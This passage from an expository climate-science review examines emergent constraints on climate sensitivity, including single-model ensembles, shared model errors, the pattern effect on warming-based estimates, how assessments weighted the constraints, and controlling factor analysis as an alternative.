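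In the doctoral thesis *Assessing the uncertainty in climate sensitivity*, Klocke (2011) varied only the constants that control clouds in one model. The ensemble resembled CMIP3 in its range of ECS, in how well its members simulated clouds and in the link between ECS and cloud feedback. Within the ensemble, errors in simulated clouds over subtropical oceans were related to ECS closely enough to narrow its range, but this relationship did not hold in CMIP3.

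Single-model ensembles can also disagree with each other. Williamson and colleagues cite a comparison of ensembles from a British and a Japanese model. Strong correlations in the British ensemble were not always present in the Japanese one, and the physical reasons for the spread in ECS also differed.

A relationship found across models from different centres can fail in a single-model ensemble. For example, the mixing index LTMI predicted low-cloud feedback but not ECS in the ensemble of Kamae and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Masson and Knutti that looked for a constraint based on temperature variability and found none. Some of its correlations had opposite signs in CMIP and in single-model ensembles.

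These failures are harder to interpret. The relationship may depend on differences between parameterisations that changing constants cannot reproduce, or the researchers may have varied constants that have little to do with the proposed mechanism. Williamson and colleagues note that changing a few constants can upset the balance between opposing processes and make the model less realistic. In Kamae's ensemble, other feedbacks probably caused much of the spread in ECS, so the result does not refute the mixing mechanism.

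Williamson and colleagues have more confidence in constraints from many centres' models than in those from a single-model ensemble, because each centre's model is its best attempt to represent the Earth. Sanderson and colleagues accept that the many-centre models cover more structures, but they worry that, while researchers can test a single-model ensemble against CMIP, they have no broader ensemble to test CMIP against.

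### Where the CMIP models might share an error

The risk depends on how closely X resembles Y. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish three types of constraint, though some published ones combine features of more than one.

| What X measures | Example | When a shared error would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier part of the same trend | Past sea-ice loss predicts future loss | If it affects the past and future differently |
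| The process thought to dominate Y | Mixing above tropical oceans predicts ECS | If it affects that process, or the models misjudge another important one |
| The response to a different disturbance | Year-to-year temperature swings predict ECS | If it affects the response to either disturbance |

Carbon in tropical soils may be one such case. A 2013 constraint by Cox and colleagues used the link between yearly tropical temperatures and the growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide to predict how much carbon tropical land would lose as it warmed. In the CMIP5 models, both the yearly link and the long-term loss depended mainly on soil respiration, the release of carbon dioxide as microbes break down organic matter.

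Many models use similar rules for how respiration increases with temperature. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth explains most of the soil carbon in the CMIP5 models, but it does not reproduce the observed amounts. Sanderson and colleagues think an ensemble like this can be a single-model ensemble "in disguise", and that the constraint may only be calibrating that one simple soil model.

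Sherwood and colleagues' mixing constraint is less vulnerable to this problem, because CMIP5 models represent the boundary layer in many different ways. The greater risk comes from processes other than boundary-layer mixing. In some single-model ensembles, deep convection or mid-level clouds caused most of the spread in ECS. Low clouds may have dominated the spread in CMIP5 partly because the models did not cover the full uncertainty in these other processes. The larger role of Southern Ocean clouds in CMIP6 shows that the main source of disagreement can change.

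### Missing processes, thresholds and biased measurements

A process missing from every model can bias a constraint even if scientists measure X perfectly. For example, Williamson and colleagues note that many models underestimate how much rain evaporates from leaves before it reaches the soil. Modellers may compensate by making plants release too much water from the soil. If X were the amount of water plants release, an accurate measurement would point to the wrong part of the models' range.

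Other omissions may matter only in a warmer world. Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow and take up carbon, but a shortage of nitrogen could limit this effect. Very few CMIP5 models included that limit, so a constraint fitted to them could overestimate future carbon uptake. In one constraint on land carbon, however, two models with a nitrogen cycle lay close to the line fitted to models without one. This is mildly reassuring, but two models are a small sample.

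Thresholds raise a similar problem, because present-day observations come from only one side of them. Williamson and colleagues mention a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Scientists consider such events unlikely, but two models with the same X could behave alike until one crossed a threshold. The seasonal constraint on Arctic sea ice has a simple version of this problem, since it begins to break down once the summer ice has gone.

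Climate models disagree about which thresholds exist and how much warming would trigger them, so researchers are unlikely to find a standard correction. Williamson and colleagues suggest testing the constraint separately on the periods before and after simulations cross a threshold.

A biased measurement of X can mislead even if the models are right. In the invented example with 20 models, where the slope was 0.28 °C per unit of X, a measurement one unit too high would raise the estimate of ECS by 0.28 °C without widening its range. Sanderson and colleagues see some value in combining two constraints on the same process, even if their observables are closely correlated across models, because the two measurements may have different biases.

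### Allowing for a difference between models and the Earth

Williamson and Sansom allow for a shared error by giving the real world its own line, whose intercept, slope and scatter can differ from the models' values:

y* = a* + b*x* + e*

An asterisk marks a real-world quantity, and e* is the real climate's distance from its line. The real slope is the models' slope b plus a discrepancy d:

b* = b + d

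The discrepancy is normally distributed around zero. Setting its spread to zero, along with the spreads for the intercept and scatter, gives the standard calculation.

There is only one Earth, so it isn't obvious what a "real slope" means. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining a long series of model generations, each representing the physics better than the last, and taking the real slope to be the one researchers would find at the end. They then ask how far the slope might move as models improve.

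To set the spread of d, researchers state how confident they are that the physical argument carries over to the real world. Take the relationship between ECS and Ψ, which has a fitted slope of 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6. Someone who thinks the relationship is "very likely" to hold (90%) allows a 5% chance that the real slope is below zero. In a normal distribution, zero is then 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so the total standard deviation is 12.1 / 1.645 = 7.3. The regression accounts for 2.6 of this, and the discrepancy has to supply the rest:

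√(7.3² − 2.6²) ≈ 6.8

Williamson and Sansom use similar reasoning for the intercept and scatter. The table gives the 66% range for ECS from the standard calculation, then the width of the 66% range under that calculation and at three levels of confidence. Values are in °C, and all the constraints use only CMIP5 models.

| Constraint | Standard range | Width, standard | Width, virtually certain (99%) | Width, very likely (90%) | Width, likely (66%) |
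|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature swings (Cox) | 2.20–3.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| Mixing index, LTMI (Sherwood) | 3.59–5.02 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 2.29 | 3.43 |
| Low-cloud reflection (Brient and Schneider) | 3.10–4.31 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 2.36 |
| Southern rain belt (Tian) | 2.66–4.14 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 2.27 |
| Seasonal low-cloud cover (Zhai) | 2.52–4.33 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.87 |

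At the near-certain level of confidence, most of the ranges barely change. At the "likely" level, the range becomes about two thirds wider for temperature swings, nearly twice as wide for low-cloud reflection and 2.4 times as wide for LTMI. The extremes change more than the middle. For temperature swings, the upper end of the 95% range rises from 4.4 °C at the highest level of confidence to 5.4 °C at the lowest.

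Zhai's range hardly changes, probably because its slope in CMIP5 was already so uncertain that the method added almost nothing. The widening therefore measures how much a constraint depends on trusting the models, and a small change doesn't show that a constraint is good.

The result also depends on a judgement that is easy to get wrong. Someone who was virtually certain about the temperature-swing constraint would have given it about a one in 200 chance of disappearing. When Schlund and colleagues retested it on the next generation of models, it had almost disappeared.

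Because the discrepancies are centred on zero, lower confidence widens the range without moving its centre much. This suits a researcher who suspects the models are wrong but does not know in which direction. It would be a poor correction for the one-layer models, which all lack a deep ocean and therefore err in the same direction.

### How much protection does a mechanism give?

Defenders of emergent constraints reply that well-understood physics limits how far the Earth can depart from the models. Williamson and colleagues compare the climate to a gas, whose pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law even though its molecules move in extremely complicated ways. Global temperature may likewise follow a simple energy balance whatever the details of the clouds, so models that omit many details could still have the right relationship between X and Y. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge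 that the analogy is imperfect, because no one can derive this balance from a full climate model as physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules.

Williamson and Sansom also defend straight-line relationships that have a sound physical basis. The real relationship will not be exactly linear, but if researchers have no reason to expect it to depart in a particular direction, a straight line is a fair summary of what they know. Even Sanderson and colleagues see an advantage in the temperature-swing constraint, which depends less on whether the models cover every feedback because swings in global temperature reflect all the feedbacks together.

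A correct mechanism can still give a wrong forecast if it is incomplete. The one-layer model conserves energy, and λ determines its eventual warming, but its forecast is wrong only because it leaves out the deep ocean. The temperature-swing constraint also had a largely sound derivation, yet it failed in CMIP6.

On the other hand, Sanderson and colleagues concede that someone can always imagine a more complete model, so the possibility of a shared error alone is not a reason to reject a particular constraint. It is more useful to check whether the models simplify the relevant process in the same way, and whether other processes could also affect Y.

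The snow constraint does well on this check because its forecast is nearly equal to the seasonal loss of albedo that satellites measure and hardly depends on the models. A shared error could still mislead researchers if real snow responded differently to a warm spring and to a warmer century, but the physics makes that unlikely. ECS combines the forcing with several feedbacks, so it is much more likely to be affected by a process that all the models have missed.

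## Does the warming already observed constrain the future better?

The warming of the past 50 years is the observable most closely related to future warming. Models that have warmed faster than the Earth since the 1970s also tend to warm more later this century, so the measured trend is a reason to doubt their projections. The mechanism is simple, and the relationship gives similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6, unlike most constraints on ECS. But the models share an error in where the ocean has warmed, which probably makes the constrained estimates too low.

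### From past warming to TCR

While the planet is warming, most of the energy imbalance N is heat flowing into the ocean. Over several decades this flow grows roughly in proportion to the warming, so N ≈ κT, where κ (kappa) is the heat the ocean takes up per degree. Substituting this into N = F − λT gives

T = F / (λ + κ)

The formula applies both to recent warming and to the simulation that defines TCR. If λ and κ are the same in both, they cancel:

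TCR = (F₂ₓ / ΔF) × ΔT

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and ΔF and ΔT are the recent increases in forcing and temperature. For example, if the forcing grew by 2 W/m² while the planet warmed by 0.9 °C, TCR would be 3.93 / 2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.8 °C.

Since ΔF is uncertain, researchers fit the line across models instead of calculating its slope. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) did this with 31 CMIP6 models in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*. The values they list for each model give a correlation of 0.73 between warming since 1975 and TCR, which could narrow the range of TCR by at most 32%. The fitted line meets the TCR axis at about 0.6 °C, whereas the formula predicts zero. Boardman and colleagues allow for such an intercept because of regression dilution and because the formula is only approximate.

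### Why the trend starts in the 1970s

The temperature record goes back to 1850, but for much of that time warming from greenhouse gases and cooling from aerosols grew together. Aerosols are fine airborne particles, many of them from burning coal and oil, that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. Scientists still do not know how strong this cooling is. Boardman and colleagues cite a present-day range of −1.6 to −0.6 W/m².

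That uncertainty has a large effect on estimates of TCR. Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.1 °C and everything except aerosols has added 3.6 W/m² of forcing. The weakest aerosol cooling in the range gives a net forcing of 3.0 W/m² and a TCR of 1.4 °C, while the strongest gives 2.0 W/m² and 2.2 °C. A sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can therefore match the long record as well as an insensitive model with weak cooling.

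Emissions of sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols, rose quickly in the middle of the 20th century, peaked in the 1970s and then declined as countries cleaned up their air. Global aerosol forcing has changed relatively little since then, so most of the growth in forcing has come from greenhouse gases, whose forcing scientists can estimate much better. Nijsse, Cox and Williamson (2020) also found that from around 1975 the forcing signal began to stand out much more clearly from the noise.

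Some aerosol uncertainty remains even after 1975. If aerosol cooling has faded faster in the real world than in the models, cleaner air has caused some of the warming attributed to greenhouse gases, and the constraint's estimate of TCR is too high. If the cooling has faded more slowly, the estimate is too low.

### What the trend implies for TCR and ECS

Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen (2019), in *Emergent constraints on Earth's transient and equilibrium response to doubled CO2*, used warming since 1970 to constrain both TCR and ECS. Nijsse, Cox and Williamson (2020) measured the warming between two 11-year averages and used a hierarchical Bayesian method that could combine several runs of the same model. Tokarska and colleagues (2020) used the warming trend from 1981 and extended the constraint to warming later this century.

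In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the constraint with 21 CMIP5 and 38 CMIP6 models, then tested it for bias. The table gives each TCR estimate in °C.

| Study | Warming period | Best estimate | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen | 1970–2005 | 1.67 | not listed | 1.17–2.16 |
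| Nijsse, Cox and Williamson | 1975–2019 | 1.68 | 1.29–2.05 | 1.0–2.3 |
| Tokarska and colleagues | 1981–2017 | 1.71 | 1.38–2.04 | not listed |
| Armour and colleagues, before correction | 1981–2014 | 1.6 | not listed | 1.1–2.1 |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1975–2019 | 1.76 | 1.43–2.09 | 1.21–2.30 |

The first three rows are the figures that Boardman and colleagues list for comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, they quote Tokarska's result as 1.6 ± 0.4 °C. The close agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use similar observations of one planet and overlapping sets of models.

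Estimates of ECS are less precise than those of TCR. According to Armour and colleagues, the published trend constraints have best estimates of 2.6 to 2.8 °C, and their 90% ranges lie within 1.5 to 4.1 °C. The group's own replication gave 2.7 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. The upper end of that range is 44% above the best estimate, compared with 31% for TCR. The correlation between the warming rate and ECS was 0.68, which could narrow the models' range by at most 27%.

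Recent warming constrains ECS less tightly than TCR, for the same reason that limited the constraint based on year-to-year temperature swings. Recent warming and TCR both depend on λ + κ, but ECS depends on λ alone. With κ at 0.7 W/m² per degree, an ECS of 3.0 °C corresponds to a TCR of 2.0 °C, and an ECS of 5.6 °C to a TCR of only 2.8 °C. A small error in the trend therefore becomes a larger error in ECS, particularly at the high end.

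### The hot-model problem

Researchers often take the average of all the models as their best forecast. This became harder to defend with CMIP6, because unusually many of its models were very sensitive to carbon dioxide, and many of those simulated more warming in recent decades than was observed. In an equally weighted average, these "hot models", as climate scientists call them, raise the forecast for every emissions scenario.

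Six of the 31 models that Boardman and colleagues used have a TCR above 2.4 °C, the top of the IPCC's 90% range, and none is below that range. Four of the six warmed by 1.24 to 1.52 °C between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024. Boardman and colleagues' best estimate of TCR corresponds to about 0.8 °C of real warming on the fitted line, so these four warmed at least one and a half times as much as the Earth.

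The trend is less useful for ruling out the other two. A high-resolution French model warmed by 0.84 °C and a version of the European model EC-Earth3 by 0.96 °C, although their TCRs are 2.48 and 2.62 °C. A researcher who discarded every model that warmed too fast would keep both, so a realistic trend does not guarantee a moderate sensitivity.

An emergent constraint keeps all the models. The next table shows its effect on the forecast of warming around 2090, relative to 1850–1900. The scenarios are the standard emissions pathways used in CMIP6, and the values are central estimates with 90% ranges in °C.

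| Emissions scenario | Models alone | Constrained by warming, 1975–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.7 (1.1–2.3) |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (1.8–3.5) |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.7 (2.6–4.7) |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.2 (3.0–5.5) |

The trend lowers all the forecasts, especially at their upper ends. Tokarska and colleagues had reached almost the same result for the very high scenario, 4.2 °C with a range of 2.9 to 5.4 °C. They concluded that the constrained forecasts were closer to the middle of the CMIP5 range than to CMIP6. In the low scenario, the constraint lowers the central estimate from the Paris agreement's 2 °C limit to below it.

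These results conflict with the cloud-based constraints. Lutsko (2020), in *Be Careful Using Historical Warming to Infer Climate Sensitivity*, pointed out that the warming trend puts ECS towards the lower end of the models' range, while constraints based on low clouds put it above the models' average. The pattern effect is one possible explanation for the difference.

### How the pattern of warming can hide a high sensitivity

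The formula for TCR assumes that λ was the same in recent decades as in the simulation with rising carbon dioxide. But λ depends on where the ocean warms. When the western tropical Pacific warms, rising air carries the heat high into the atmosphere and spreads it across the tropics. This strengthens the temperature inversion over the cooler eastern Pacific, where low clouds thicken and reflect more sunlight. The planet then loses more energy per degree of warming, so λ is high. When the eastern Pacific or the Southern Ocean warms, λ is lower because feedbacks there amplify the warming.

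Between 1981 and 2014 the western Pacific warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean cooled. CMIP5 and CMIP6 models generally simulated a more even pattern, with somewhat more warming in the eastern Pacific. The pattern they simulated for recent decades resembled their long-run pattern after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, so their recent λ was close to their long-term λ. In the real world the two values may be very different.

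The next table shows the consequence using the formula T = F / (λ + κ). It assumes that forcing grows by 0.48 W/m² per decade and that κ is 0.7. The values are illustrative.

| Climate | λ in recent decades | Long-term λ | ECS (°C) | Recent warming (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 1.97 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| High sensitivity, masked by the pattern | 1.97 | 0.79 | 5.0 | 0.18 |
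| High sensitivity, no masking | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5.0 | 0.32 |

The second climate has a trend of 0.18 °C per decade and an ECS of 5 °C. If all the models in an ensemble resemble the first and third rows, measuring that trend appears to rule out an ECS of 5 °C, but only because the ensemble contains no model like the second climate.

Sanderson and colleagues warned about this kind of shared error. Retesting the constraint on CMIP6 could not reveal it because both generations of models get the pattern wrong.

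### Testing the objection in eight models

Armour and colleagues looked for this bias in the eight models that had at least three historical runs and enough output to calculate λ accurately. For each run, they calculated λ over 1981–2014 and converted it into an effective sensitivity, F₂ₓ/λ, which is the ECS a model would have if its recent feedbacks continued indefinitely.

Natural variability caused effective sensitivity to differ widely between runs of a single model. Across all the runs, differences in effective sensitivity explained 61% of the variance in the warming rate, and runs with an effective sensitivity near 2 °C tended to warm about as fast as the Earth. The observed rate of 0.18 °C per decade implied an effective sensitivity of 2.3 °C, with a range of 1.9 to 2.7 °C.

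The researchers then compared these runs with simulations that used only the atmospheric part of each model, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The atmosphere-only runs therefore had the real pattern of warming. Both sets of runs used the same atmospheric physics, so any difference in effective sensitivity had to come from the pattern.

With the observed pattern, the average effective sensitivity fell to 2.1 °C, ranging from 1.3 to 3.2 °C across models. Effective sensitivity barely changed in the three models with low ECS but dropped substantially in the other five. A likely reason is that high-ECS models get much of their sensitivity from clouds over the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean. When those regions cool, the feedbacks that make the models sensitive have little effect.

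Armour and colleagues used the relationship between effective sensitivity and warming to estimate how fast each model would have warmed with the right warming pattern. All eight corrected trends were close to the observed rate, and the correlation between the trend and ECS nearly disappeared. The average correction was −0.09 °C per decade with this method, −0.05 with one based on each model's λ and κ, and −0.06 in a simple two-layer model. These corrections are large compared with the observed trend of 0.18 °C per decade.

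They also pushed a full climate model, CESM1-CAM5, towards the observed pattern in two ways. In five runs they adjusted the winds over the far south to match the real ones. In nine others they added meltwater from Antarctica, which the standard CMIP simulations leave out. Both changes cooled parts of the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean, lowered the effective sensitivity and slowed global warming.

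### How much of the constraint survives

The results from Armour and colleagues weaken the evidence against high sensitivity but do not show that sensitivity is high. Their correction therefore raises the upper end of the range more than the lower end, and they suggest that the published ranges may still be useful lower bounds. The IPCC had already judged it more likely than not that trend constraints were biased low, but it had no studies that measured the bias.

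Armour and colleagues estimated how the hottest models would have warmed with the observed pattern, but did not show this in a full simulation. They adjusted only one complete model, CESM1-CAM5, and call for similar experiments with models whose ECS exceeds about 4 °C. If such models cannot produce the observed pattern at all, their warming is still evidence against them.

The calculation also assumes that the pattern does not depend on ECS. Some recent studies suggest that it does, because models with stronger low-cloud feedbacks may better reproduce the cooling of the eastern Pacific. That would make a high ECS easier to reconcile with the observed trend.

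Boardman and colleagues accept that the pattern effect may weaken the constraint, but they note that the size of the bias depends on the choice of sea temperature dataset. They add, correctly, that most studies of the effect concern ECS rather than TCR, though Armour and colleagues repeated their analysis for TCR and found similar results. Constraining TCR avoids having to separate λ from κ, but the estimate can still be biased if λ changes with the pattern of warming.

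### Natural variability and the record warmth since 2023

Part of the recent trend is chance, because natural swings in the ocean can speed up or slow warming for decades. Boardman and colleagues reduced the shorter swings by averaging temperatures over 11 years. They also tried 10,000 random combinations of model runs, and the result barely changed.

They then checked whether their method underestimated the slower swings. In simulations without human influence, the variability in one model was 2.7 times larger than they had assumed. Applying that factor to the observations widened the 90% range of TCR only slightly, from 1.28–2.33 °C to 1.18–2.42 °C, since most of the uncertainty comes from scatter between models. But this test treats variability as noise equally likely to raise or lower the trend. If the eastern Pacific cooling was natural, it pushed the trend in one direction, and widening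 the range around the same centre does not correct for that.

The years 2023 and 2024 were the warmest on record, and 2024 was the first to exceed 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. These years and the hot models led scientists to ask whether sensitivity was higher than they had thought. Boardman and colleagues tested this by extending the end of the observational record from 2019 to 2024. Their best estimate of TCR rose from 1.76 to 1.81 °C, and the 90% range moved from 1.21–2.30 °C to 1.28–2.33 °C. They concluded that the record years do not justify raising the likely range.

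The change is small partly because two hot years count for little in an 11-year average. However, a five-year window gave much the same TCR. A strong El Niño also helped warm both years, which makes them less informative about the long-term trend.

Revisions to the temperature data changed the estimate more than the additional years did. Boardman and colleagues estimated a TCR 0.08 °C higher than Nijsse, Cox and Williamson had for the same period, 1975 to 2019. They attribute the difference mainly to newer temperature datasets, including a revision of the British record that increased the warming measured since about 2000.

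### Evidence from the energy imbalance

Satellite measurements of the energy imbalance give another way to estimate λ. For changes over a decade, the energy budget becomes

ΔN = ΔF − λΔT

If forcing and temperature rise at known rates, a faster increase in the imbalance means a smaller λ and a higher sensitivity. With the illustrative rates of 0.48 W/m² per decade for forcing and 0.18 °C per decade for warming, the imbalance grows by 0.13 W/m² per decade if λ is 1.97 and by 0.34 if λ is 0.79. The trend in the imbalance can therefore distinguish two climates that have warmed equally fast, provided their recent values of λ differ.

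Armour and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind for 1985 to 2014, which combined the satellite record with observed warming and the IPCC's estimates of forcing. It gave an effective sensitivity of 2.0 °C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.1 °C. This agrees with the sensitivity implied by the warming rate, but both results describe the same decades and the same unusual ocean pattern, so the agreement does not show that long-term ECS is low.

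Boardman and colleagues mention a recent argument for a higher ECS, about 4.5 °C, on the grounds that the decline in the Earth's reflectivity indicates a strong amplifying feedback. The argument's weak point is aerosols, because cleaner air also makes the planet reflect less sunlight, both directly and through its effect on clouds. If falling aerosol levels caused more of the decline, feedbacks caused less of it, and the implied ECS is lower.

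### If the ocean pattern changes

How useful the recent trend is as a forecast depends on why the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean cooled. Armour and colleagues list several possible explanations, including an extreme phase of a natural Pacific cycle, Antarctic meltwater, and errors in how models represent ozone loss, aerosols or the response to carbon dioxide itself. A natural cycle would eventually reverse, while a response to rising greenhouse gases could last much longer.

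If the 1981–2014 pattern continued through this century, the effective sensitivity would stay near 2 °C and warming would be near the lower end of the IPCC's projections. If the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean began to warm faster, as models project and evidence from past climates supports, the effective sensitivity would rise and warming would speed up. Warming could then reach or exceed the upper end of those projections if ECS is high.

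## How much weight do climate assessments give these constraints, and what could replace them?

Climate assessments give emergent constraints on ECS little weight. Constraints based on recent warming put ECS below 3 °C, several cloud-based ones put it near 4 °C, and researchers have no agreed way to combine them. The World Climate Research Programme left them out of the main calculation in its 2020 assessment, and adding them changed the result by only 0.1 °C. Controlling factor analysis could replace them. With this method, researchers fit a relationship to historical data alone, then test it on each climate model's simulated future.

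### Combining constraints that disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in statistical method. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) applied the same least-squares regression to 17 constraints based on the present-day climate, but the best estimates of ECS still ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 °C. The researchers took this range as evidence that ECS is above 2.8 °C.

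That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a least-squares fit would have given roughly the models' average even if the constraint were worthless, and that average also lies between 2.8 and 4.2 °C.

The simplest way to combine several constraints is to average them, but the uncertainty of the average depends on whether their errors are related. *Multiple constraints revisited* (2018), a conference paper, calls this a major unresolved issue. If n constraints each have an error σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ (rho), the error of the average is

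σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The table applies this to eleven constraints, each with an illustrative error of 0.6 °C.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of constraints could not reduce the error below 0.42 °C. No one knows the real correlation. Researchers can calculate how observables correlate across models, but that calculation does not reveal a bias that all the models share.

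Sherwood, Webb and colleagues cite a first attempt to formally combine eleven published constraints. The method fits a joint normal distribution to ECS and the observables across the models, then uses the real measurements to find the most likely ECS. With a single, perfectly measured observable, it reduces to ordinary regression.

One version estimates the correlations between the constraints from the models. Eleven observables have 55 pairwise correlations, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen models, and the method can fail if some constraints are too similar. The other version assumes that the constraints are related only because each is related to ECS. It works better with few models, but it counts two measurements of the same cloud process as separate evidence. Both versions can also widen the range to allow for inflated correlations.

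Without that allowance, the version that estimates correlations gave an ECS of 4.1 ± 0.8 °C (a 95% range). The simpler version, with a large allowance, gave 4.0 ± 1.3 °C. Because the two versions differ in both method and allowance, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the correlations. The central value barely changed because most of the constraints pointed to a high ECS. If they did so because of a shared error, combining them does not remove that error.

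### The 2020 assessment

In 1979 a report for the US National Research Council put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues narrowed it to a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, mainly by raising the lower end. Their range is for the effective sensitivity from the 150-year regression.

The assessment combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the 19th century, and climates of the distant past. The feedback evidence alone gave a λ of 1.30 ± 0.44 W/m² per degree (one standard deviation) and a 66% range for ECS of 2.3 to 4.6 °C.

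To see what emergent constraints would add, the researchers first converted them into estimates of λ, because features of today's climate are more closely related to feedbacks than to the forcing from carbon dioxide. The estimates averaged 1.01, and leaving out the constraints that had failed the tests of Caldwell and colleagues changed the average by no more than 0.05.

They then gave this estimate a standard deviation of 0.6, about 40% larger than that of the feedback evidence. They considered the regression errors too small for three reasons. Researchers may have chosen the details of an observable, knowingly or not, to strengthen its correlation with ECS. The method assumes that the models are complete and unbiased in every respect that matters for λ except the observable. Few of the constraints had a verified mechanism linking one observable to the sum of all the feedbacks.

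Even with this wider uncertainty, the researchers left emergent constraints out of the main calculation. Many had no confirmed mechanism or had not held up in other ensembles. Some also used the same observations of low clouds as the feedback evidence, so including both could count the same information twice. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of standard deviation was ad hoc.

They did include the constraints in a separate test that treated them as independent of all other evidence, which gave them as much influence as possible.

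| Calculation | 66% range for ECS (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| With emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0 | 2.4–4.8 |
| Without the feedback evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |

A rough calculation shows why the constraints had so little effect. The main result corresponds to a λ of about 1.27 ± 0.26. When two normally distributed estimates are combined, each counts in proportion to 1/σ², so the emergent constraints, with a standard deviation of 0.6, get a weight of about 16%. The combined λ is 1.23, which raises ECS from 3.1 to 3.2 °C. If the standard deviation had been 0.3, the constraints would have had a weight of 43% and raised ECS to 3.4 °C.

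The constraints' small influence therefore partly reflects how far the researchers trusted them. That judgement looks sound in hindsight, since most of the constraints that Schlund and colleagues retested on CMIP6 models became weaker. The choice of prior had a larger effect than the constraints did. When Sherwood, Webb and colleagues used a flat prior on ECS instead of flat priors on the individual feedbacks, the 66% range became 2.8 to 4.5 °C.

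### The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report

A year later, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C for ECS, with a 66% range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.0 °C. Unlike Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, the IPCC counted emergent constraints as a separate line of evidence, alongside feedback physics, the temperature record and past climates.

The IPCC chapter keeps emergent constraints apart from direct estimates, even when both use the same observations. For example, it estimates ECS directly from the cooling and forcing at the Last Glacial Maximum, and separately assesses constraints based on simulations of that period. This separation is useful because a direct estimate does not assume that a correlation across models holds in the real world.

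Several constraints depend on short-term variability, but the chapter concludes with high confidence that feedbacks estimated from year-to-year changes in the planet's energy budget "do not provide a direct estimate of ECS". Those changes mix several kinds of variability, including El Niño and monthly weather, which involve different feedbacks. In climate models, feedbacks estimated this way are only weakly correlated with ECS, and detecting even that correlation takes simulations several centuries long.

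Satellites have measured the energy budget accurately only since the early 2000s, and the resulting estimates are unstable. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues report that data for 2001 to 2013 gave a λ of 1.18 ± 0.58, but adding two more years lowered it to 0.27 ± 0.47. The central values correspond to ECS values of 3.3 °C and nearly 15 °C.

According to the IPCC chapter, the link between short-term and long-term behaviour is stronger for individual processes, such as clouds or water vapour. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues likewise have fewer concerns about constraints on single feedbacks than about constraints on ECS.

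Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) report in *ClimateBench v2.0* that scientists have not agreed on how observations of the present climate can constrain projections. They note that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, its most recent, used observations to narrow its projections of global temperature, ocean heat uptake and sea-level rise. Rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extreme weather remain difficult to constrain.

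### The case for a more direct method

Nowack and Watson-Parris make three criticisms of emergent constraints:

- The link between the observable and the future response is indirect. A modelling group could adjust its model until the observable matched the real one without making the forecast any more accurate.
- One or two simple quantities are unlikely to capture why such complex models disagree.
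- Searching many variables for strong correlations turns up some by chance.

They propose controlling factor analysis as an alternative. It extends the approach in Klein and colleagues' review, in which the change in low cloud is a sum of contributions from its controlling factors, such as sea temperature and inversion strength. Machine learning makes it possible to include many more factors.

An emergent constraint fits a line to one data point per model, so it has a few dozen points, and those points include the models' future responses. Controlling factor analysis instead fits a function to each model's monthly history, and separately to real observations. This gives hundreds of data points per model without using any future responses in the fit.

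### How controlling factor analysis works

Researchers start by choosing the quantity y that they want to forecast, such as the effect of clouds on the energy budget, and the factors X that physical theory says control it. They then use historical data to learn a function

y(t) ≈ f(X(t); θ)

Here t is time and θ (theta) is the set of coefficients that describe how strongly y responds to each factor. Researchers fit the function separately to each climate model's simulation of the past and to real observations. This gives one function f_k for each model k and one function f_obs for the real world.

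Next, they check each function on years they left out of the fit. An unusual year, such as the strong El Niño of 2015–16, makes a good test.

The following test is possible only with models. Researchers take the changes in the controlling factors from model k's simulation of a warmer world, ΔX_k, and put them into the function they learned from the same model's past. They then compare the result with the change in y that the model actually simulated:

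Δy_k ≈ f_k(ΔX_k)

If the two agree across many models, the relationships learned from the past still hold in a much warmer climate. Nowack and Watson-Parris call such relationships climate-invariant.

Finally, researchers replace each model's function with the observed one but keep the model's changes in the controlling factors:

Δy_k, constrained = f_obs(ΔX_k)

This produces a corrected forecast for every model. The final range combines the spread of these forecasts with the errors found in the warmer-world test.

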